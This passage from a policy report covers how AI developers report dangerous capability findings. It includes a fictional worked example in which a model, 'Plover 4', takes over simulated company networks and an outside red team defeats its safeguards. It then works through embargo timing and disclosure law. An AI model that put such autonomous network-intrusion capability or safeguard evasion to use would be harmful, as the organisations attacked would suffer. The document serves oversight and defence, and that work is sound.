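Some of the omissions changed what readers would conclude. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress. But it had used a version with only one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which created the test, later used a harder version that required models to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that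 the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on three more, though the humans had taken the harder version of the virology test.

All three reports predate STREAM, so the sample doesn't test compliance with it. They were also among the most detailed reports available, so they aren't typical of the industry. Reed and his co-authors, who helped write the standard, had the impression that reporting was improving.

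Later reviews are broader but less detailed. In June 2026, Reuel and colleagues examined about 102,000 public results from 5,816 models, mostly on general abilities. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outside party had reported the same result, outsiders had provided 16.6% of these settings and developers none. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. When several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. An overseer should therefore be wary of any single score reported without its settings.

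*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the promises in 12 developers' safety policies against 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores don't cover reports, but an overseer has little to check a company's reports against if the company promises little. A developer that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so developers could improve a lot by adopting practices already in use.

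### Templates for flaws and incidents

Most publicly known software flaws have a CVE identifier, such as CVE-2021-44228 for the Log4j flaw. Because everyone uses the same label, a hospital can match one company's warning with another's patch. But vendors often assign identifiers for their own products and have some discretion over what counts as a separate flaw. The CVE system also depends heavily on a US government contract, which nearly lapsed in April 2025.

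An overseer could easily give each finding a permanent number when the first notice arrives. Interim reports, redaction logs and embargo notices would all include that number, which by itself reveals nothing about the finding.

It is better for the report to record the threshold, the baseline and the type of user separately than to combine them into a severity score. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10 using fixed questions, such as whether an attacker needs a password. Analysts often answer these differently for the same flaw, and the decimal point makes the result look more exact than it is. The base score also measures how bad an attack could be, not how likely one is, so it doesn't identify the few flaws that attackers exploit. A capability is even harder to reduce to one number, because the danger depends on the user's skill and on whether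 the safeguards work.

California's SB 53 requires only four basic facts about an incident, which don't include the model's version or what the developer has done about the problem. These may be enough to start a discussion of an incident, but they would be inadequate for reporting a finding. The California Legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in the law's preamble, but it prescribed no fields for the summaries of internal-use risk, where a finding is most likely to appear. Developers submit both incident reports and these summaries through a confidential portal, described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

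The European Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents on 4 November 2025, with set fields that follow the Code of Practice, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission said the template would make reports more consistent, according to MLex (2025).

Two ideas in the Code's treatment of incidents would also suit capability findings. The first is that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as stated in the Code's text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that nobody yet knows whether this will hold in practice. The second is that relevant information is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten before a company realises it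 has had an incident. Testers should therefore record versions and settings as they work, because they may be unable to reconstruct them in the three days before a notice is due.

### Standard forms and free text

Fixed fields let an overseer compare reports. If five developers state their elicitation effort in hours, an official can easily see that one of them spent only a few hours. Software can also check for missing entries, match version numbers and flag late updates. These comparisons and checks are not easy when each company sends a 200-page document in its own format.

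The main danger is that companies will complete the forms without disclosing anything useful. Lawyers will find a legally safe sentence for each box and reuse it, much as Unisys described cyberattacks as hypothetical when it already knew of two. Templates can make this easier. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written as if by an imaginary developer, is a helpful starting point, but a careless company could copy it and change the name. Reuel and colleagues add that checklists take a lot of effort, duplicate work that developers already do for their system cards, and have seldom been widely adopted.

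It helps to ask developers specific questions. McCaslin and colleagues asked about the question-writers' experience and whether anyone had independently checked the answers, rather than whether the developer had described how it built the test. They also found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. An overseer should send back any entry that would be equally true of another company's model.

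A form also can't cover everything. Anthropic once told METR privately that some of its published experiments had methodological problems, and no standard field would have prompted that. The best format is probably the ten fields, made machine-readable, followed by a free-text answer to one question: "What else would you want to know if you were in our position?" Developers could export versions, settings and scores straight from their test logs, which would save time and prevent copying errors.

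### A sample first notice

The company, model and finding below are invented. On Thursday 4 March 2027, staff at Larkfield AI had good reason to suspect the danger, and the company sent this confidential notice to its overseer the next day.

| Field | Larkfield's entry | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Model and use | Plover 4, version 4.0.2. Unreleased. 40 named staff can use it, down from 300. No outside access. | The overseer knows that the danger is confined to one company. |
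| Claim | May meet our "severe" cyber threshold, which is taking over a well-defended company network without human help. | "May" is enough to require a notice. |
| Results | Without safeguards, it took over 7 of 20 simulated networks. With safeguards, 1 of 20. Nobody has yet tried to defeat the safeguards. | The last sentence stops readers from treating 1 in 20 as the worst case. |
| Elicitation | Four testers, 60 hours in total, standard tools, no extra training. | A modest effort, so the true capability may be higher. |
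| Baseline | Plover 3, without safeguards, took over 1 of 20. No human comparison yet. | Shows a large jump between models, but not how much the model adds to an attacker's skill. |
| Uncertainty | The true success rate without safeguards could be from about 15% to 59%. The simulated networks had no staff watching for intruders. | The range reflects only the small number of tests. The second doubt suggests that real networks would be harder. |
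| Who tested | Our own security team. | The overseer may want its testing institute to repeat the work. |
| Decision | On 4 March our head of safety postponed the release and restricted internal access. | Names someone the overseer can call. |
| Withheld | Test scripts and transcripts, which attackers could reuse. They support the claim. Available through the secure channel. | Gives one reason, and the overseer can still see the material. |
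| Next update | 19 March, with results from a red team's attempt to defeat the safeguards. | If nothing arrives that day, the overseer should call. |

The entries come to fewer than 200 words, and none of them would help anyone break into a network. Larkfield could write them in an hour or two if its testers had kept decent notes.

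## A worked example from first test result to public report

Larkfield AI, the company in the sample notice, is fictional, as are the events in this example. The example assumes that a law with the deadlines suggested in earlier sections is in force. By February 2027, Larkfield had 300 of its staff using its unreleased model, Plover 4, to write and check code.

### From the first result to the first notice

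On Monday 22 February, two testers ran Plover 4 without its safeguards and had it attack five simulated company networks. It took over three; the previous model, Plover 3, had taken over one of 20. With only five networks, the true success rate could have been anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and a single mistake in the set-up could have explained all three successes.

Larkfield chose to check the result before reporting it, and had ten working days to do so. It could have told the overseer the same day, but if every developer immediately reported every surprising result, most reports would be false alarms. Larkfield also let all 300 people keep using the model while it checked. That was a riskier choice, since Larkfield could have restricted access at once and restored it if the result turned out to be wrong.

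Two other testers then built 15 new networks, because rerunning the original five would have repeated any fault in them. Plover 4 took over four of the 15, or 27%. Larkfield's notice combined the two rounds as seven of 20, or 35%. That figure is probably too high, because the company only ran the second round after an unusually high result in the first. Even the new result could have been luck. If the two models were equally skilled, Plover 4 would do this much better than Plover 3 about 9% of the time.

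That was still enough to suspect that Plover 4 *might* meet the danger threshold, so the clock started on Thursday 4 March, when the security team received the results. The alternative was to wait for the company's risk committee to meet on 1 April. Larkfield cut access to 40 people and sent its notice on Friday 5 March. It could have waited until Sunday, but was unlikely to learn anything important over the weekend.

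The table shows the latest date on which the overseer would have heard under different rules. Larkfield released Plover 4 on 15 June.

| Deadline | Clock starts on suspicion, 4 March | Clock starts on the committee's decision, 1 April |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | Sunday 7 March | Sunday 4 April |
| Four business days | Wednesday 10 March | Wednesday 7 April |
| 15 days | Friday 19 March | Friday 16 April |
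| Disclosure only at deployment | Tuesday 15 June | Tuesday 15 June |

A 15-day deadline would have delayed the news by 12 days compared with a 72-hour one. Waiting for the committee would have delayed it by four weeks under any of the three deadlines.

### Warning defenders and testing the safeguards

Over the weekend, the testers read the transcripts. In five of the seven networks, Plover 4 had got in through backup software, using similar, previously unknown flaws in products from four companies. Larkfield told all four makers on Monday 8 March. It could have reported the flaws through Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House announced in July 2026 to check flaws found with AI and pass them to defenders. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that Gold Eagle has started taking reports, but that the announcement gave no figures on repair times. Larkfield already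 knew who had to fix the flaws, so telling them directly was quicker.

On 9 March, the overseer approved a list of 12 organisations to warn, including the four makers, several cloud companies and the national cybersecurity agency. All 12 received the warning the next day. The overseer could also have warned every hospital and water company, but the news would then almost certainly have leaked.

From 15 March, the four makers could also use Plover 4 to search their own products. Larkfield checked their security first, because a warning alone would have been safer if one of them had poor security. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes a similar condition for the roughly 150 organisations that joined that programme in its second round.

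The best evidence for giving defenders access also comes from Glasswing. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared large US companies that had early access to Claude Mythos Preview with Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The companies with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the Chinese companies, and took no longer than before to fix them. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. But the number of exploited flaws didn't change, so the lower share mostly reflects the increase in disclosures. The results are better evidence that the extra disclosures did no harm than that attacks became rarer. Anthropic also chose which companies got access, and Mosk's data don't show whether users installed the patches.

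*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic model, offers a reason to give defenders a head start. Defenders must build and test a patch, while attackers only need to build an exploit, so giving both sides the same AI speeds up attackers more. Giving defenders the AI first was the developer's best choice in 80–95% of the model's runs. The inputs came from an elicitation exercise with language models rather than from measured repair times, so the percentages are much less convincing than the reasoning.

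The makers received a version of Plover 4 that refused fewer requests. Ordinary safeguards can hinder defenders. According to Commey, when Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in, commercial models refused to analyse the real attack commands, so the company had to finish the work with an open-weight model on its own machines.

Meanwhile, an outside red team tried to defeat the safeguards that ordinary customers would get. In its update of 19 March, Larkfield reported that Plover 4 had taken over six of 20 networks with those safeguards in place, nearly as many as without them. Larkfield might have released the model if it had relied on its own earlier result of one in 20, from tests in which nobody tried to defeat the safeguards. Instead, it kept the release on hold and added a system to monitor users' requests. When the red team tried again in late April, the model took over only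 one network.

On 1 April the committee decided that Plover 4 met the threshold, and this appeared in the next day's update. The overseer then told other frontier developers about the finding and asked them to run a safe version of the test. O'Brien and colleagues list such checks among the ways a government could find out whether a capability is already widespread. No other model took over more than two of 20 networks, so the overseer saw no reason to end the embargo early.

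### Setting the end of the embargo

The overseer had set the end date in March. A useful public notice would advise hospitals and other organisations to isolate their backup systems, but that advice would also point attackers to those systems. The overseer could have published the finding at once, as OpenAI did with Astra, and the advice later, but it chose to wait and publish both together.

To decide how long to wait, it used a much simpler version of the economic model of software flaws described earlier. "Exposure" means the share of vulnerable systems that nobody has yet protected. There are three assumptions:

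- Each week, there is a 4% chance that misusers get a similar capability from another source. The average wait is then 25 weeks. This is in line with an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported by Commey, that leading open-weight models perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.
- Defenders on the list remove 10% of the remaining exposure each week.
- Publication adds as much harm as three weeks in which misusers have the capability and the public doesn't know.

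Another week of secrecy reduces exposure, and therefore the harm from publication, by 10%. That is equivalent to preventing 0.3 weeks of secret misuse. But if misusers already have the capability, the extra week allows another week of secret misuse. The overseer should therefore keep waiting while the chance that misusers have it is below 30%. That chance is 1 − 0.96^*t* after *t* weeks, which is 28% after eight weeks and 31% after nine, so the best embargo is nine weeks, from 5 March to 7 May.

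More generally, if *p* is the weekly chance that misusers get the capability, *r* is the weekly reduction in exposure, and *a* is the harm from publication, measured in weeks, the best time to publish is the first week *t* in which 1 − (1 − *p*)^*t* is at least *r* × *a*.

| Change to one assumption | Best embargo |
|---|---|
| None | 9 weeks |
| Misusers have an 8% weekly chance of getting the capability | 5 weeks |
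| Defenders remove only 5% of the exposure each week | 4 weeks |
| Publication adds as much harm as six weeks of secret misuse | 23 weeks, so the 90-day limit applies |
| Publication adds as much harm as half a week | 2 weeks |

Slower defenders should get a shorter embargo because they remove less of the exposure in each week of secrecy. If they removed only 5% a week, a 12-week embargo would do more harm than publishing immediately. An overseer should therefore be wary of a company that asks for more time because it has made little progress. The last row is closer to the Astra case, where the public notice gave attackers little help.

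Under the original assumptions, any embargo of seven to 12 weeks keeps harm within 2% of the lowest possible level, so a week or two either way within that range matters very little. Immediate publication would do 57% more harm than the minimum.

Commey gives a formula for a related question, the chance that a typical defender finishes preparing before misusers get the capability and before the head start ends. If *μ* is the rate at which defenders finish, *λ* is the rate at which misusers get the capability and *τ* is the length of the head start, the chance is *μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)). With Larkfield's numbers, it is about 53% over nine weeks, or 31% if defenders work half as fast. Even with unlimited time it would be only 72%, because misusers would sometimes get the capability before defenders finished.

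The calculation depends on a guess about how harmful publication is. Nobody has measured that harm for an AI capability, and changing the guess moved the best embargo from two weeks to 23. The weekly chance is also unlikely to stay constant, since a rival could release a similar model tomorrow or not for a year. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) describes an easier case, in which researchers know that attackers need at least nine months to discover a flaw. Secrecy would add little risk during those months, but Larkfield had no guarantee of a similar delay.

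The calculation also treats all exposure as equal. Mosk found that after Glasswing began, outside researchers who had hunted for flaws in the participating companies' software found more flaws in other companies' software instead. If attackers moved in the same way, protecting the 12 organisations would partly shift attacks to others. A formula can't determine whether it is fair to make a hospital outside the list bear that risk, so the overseer has to judge.

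### The public notice and the full report

By 7 May, three of the four makers had released patches. The fourth asked the overseer to extend the embargo to 3 June, the 90-day limit. The calculation was little help because a 12-week embargo was almost as good as a nine-week one. The overseer refused because attackers could now study the three patches and look for the same weakness in the fourth product.

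The public notice named Larkfield and Plover 4, gave the results with and without safeguards, and advised everyone to isolate their backup systems. It mentioned that one maker had not finished its patch, but did not name the maker, since that would have directed attackers to its customers. Larkfield could have waited until the release to publish the notice, but other organisations would then have had 39 fewer days to prepare.

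Larkfield also published a cryptographic commitment to the test records it was withholding. This is a short code calculated from a file. Anyone who later sees the file can repeat the calculation, and a different result would show that the file had been changed. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that Anthropic used such commitments when it announced Mythos Preview, when over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. A commitment stops a company from secretly rewriting its records, but it doesn't show that the tests were any good.

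The full report came out with the model on 15 June. It had the ten fields suggested earlier, a redaction log and the red team's own statement, and it gave the results of the two rounds of tests separately. It also gave the dates of the first result, the trigger, the first notice, each group's warning and the end of the embargo, so that readers could check the timing. They could not have done so from an ordinary system card that referred them to the May notice. Vendors and coordinators seldom publish such dates for software flaws, according to *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026), which describes a framework that judges vendors by nine dates in the life of a flaw.

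### What present law would require

The laws in force or due to take effect by January 2027 would not have required the notice of 5 March. Nothing had happened outside a test, so there was no critical safety incident to report in California or New York. For New York's 72-hour deadline to start, a developer must at least have facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

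If Larkfield was a large developer under SB 53 and its next summary of internal-use risk to the state was due on 31 March, that summary could have been the first required document to mention the finding. As with Astra, it might not have covered misuse by future customers. If Larkfield sold the model in Europe and had signed the EU's Code of Practice, its model report would have been due by 15 June.

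The public had even less claim to early notice. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, concluded that a US company may have no clear duty to publish alarming test results that involve no data breach, consumer harm, effect on investors or industry-specific rule. The government might have learned of the finding through voluntary testing, but a company like Larkfield could choose not to sign a testing agreement. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI.

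Giving defenders access could have changed Larkfield's duties in California, because sharing a model counts as deployment under SB 53 unless the purpose is mainly development or evaluation. The makers of the backup software used Plover 4 mainly to repair their own products. That looks more like use than evaluation, so Larkfield may have had to publish a transparency report on 15 March, in the second week of the embargo. A developer that wanted to keep its finding quiet would therefore have a reason to deny defenders access.

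The July FRONTIER text would avoid this problem with its exception for confidential releases. Anthropic was more open in April 2026. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that it published a 244-page system card for Mythos Preview without releasing the model generally. But Mosk quotes Anthropic's statement that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so even an open developer may give defenders a head start before it publishes.

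### Three variations

#### The weights are already public

Suppose Larkfield had released Plover 4's weights in January. The first notice would still be due on the same day, but the best embargo would be zero instead of nine weeks, because the calculation would start with a 100% chance that misusers have the capability. Commey similarly argues that if a hostile state already has an equivalent model, restricting access would not take the capability away from that state but could leave defenders without it.

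The overseer should publish the finding and the advice on backup systems within days, after a quick check for obvious errors. It should still report the flaws privately to the four makers and keep the prompts secret. Some misusers may be able to download the model but lack the hardware to run it. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 specialised chips for its Kimi K3 model. This gives defenders a little time, but better-funded attackers may be able to run the model immediately.

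An outsider could tell the process had failed if independent researchers publicly demonstrated the capability and, a week later, Larkfield's page for the model still gave the old, lower estimate of its danger.

#### The result is a testing error

In this version, Plover 4 finds no flaws in backup software. On 24 March the government's testing institute rebuilds the networks and discovers that Larkfield's set-up script left a file of administrators' passwords where the model could read it. Both pairs of testers had used the script, so building new networks hadn't removed the fault. Without the file, Plover 4 takes over one network in 20, the same as Plover 3.

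Larkfield should withdraw its notice without penalty, and that same day the overseer should tell everyone who received the warning. Larkfield would have lost about three weeks to the false alarm, and the 12 organisations would have lost some time too. The overseer should also publish a short explanation of the error, because other developers may use similar scripts.

The process would appear to have failed if an embargo disappeared from the overseer's public list, or was marked "withdrawn", without an explanation of the fault or a result from a repeated test. Outsiders should be especially suspicious if the company releases a powerful model shortly afterwards, because they couldn't tell whether the test was really faulty or the fault was claimed for convenience.

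#### The finding leaks in the second week

Suppose a newspaper reports on Tuesday 16 March that Larkfield has built an AI that "can break into any company". The overseer and Larkfield should publish the finding and its severity that day. They should also correct the exaggeration, since Plover 4 took over seven of 20 simulated networks that had no staff watching for intruders. If the story mentions backup software, they should also publish the advice on isolating it. Otherwise, they can withhold that advice until the patches are ready. Refusing to comment would only keep defenders from getting accurate information about something attackers had already read.

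*Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (Tauschek, 2026) describes a similar case at Anthropic, which on 26 March 2026 exposed more than 3,000 internal files that it had wrongly marked as public. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that the files revealed the existence of Mythos, which a leaked blog post described as "a step change" in AI performance. Anthropic announced the model and Project Glasswing 12 days after the leak. Under the rule suggested here, it would have had to publish the finding and its severity as soon as the files leaked.

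In Larkfield's case, an outsider should conclude that the process had failed if neither the company nor the overseer had confirmed or corrected the newspaper story within a day of its appearance, and hospitals still had no other source of information.
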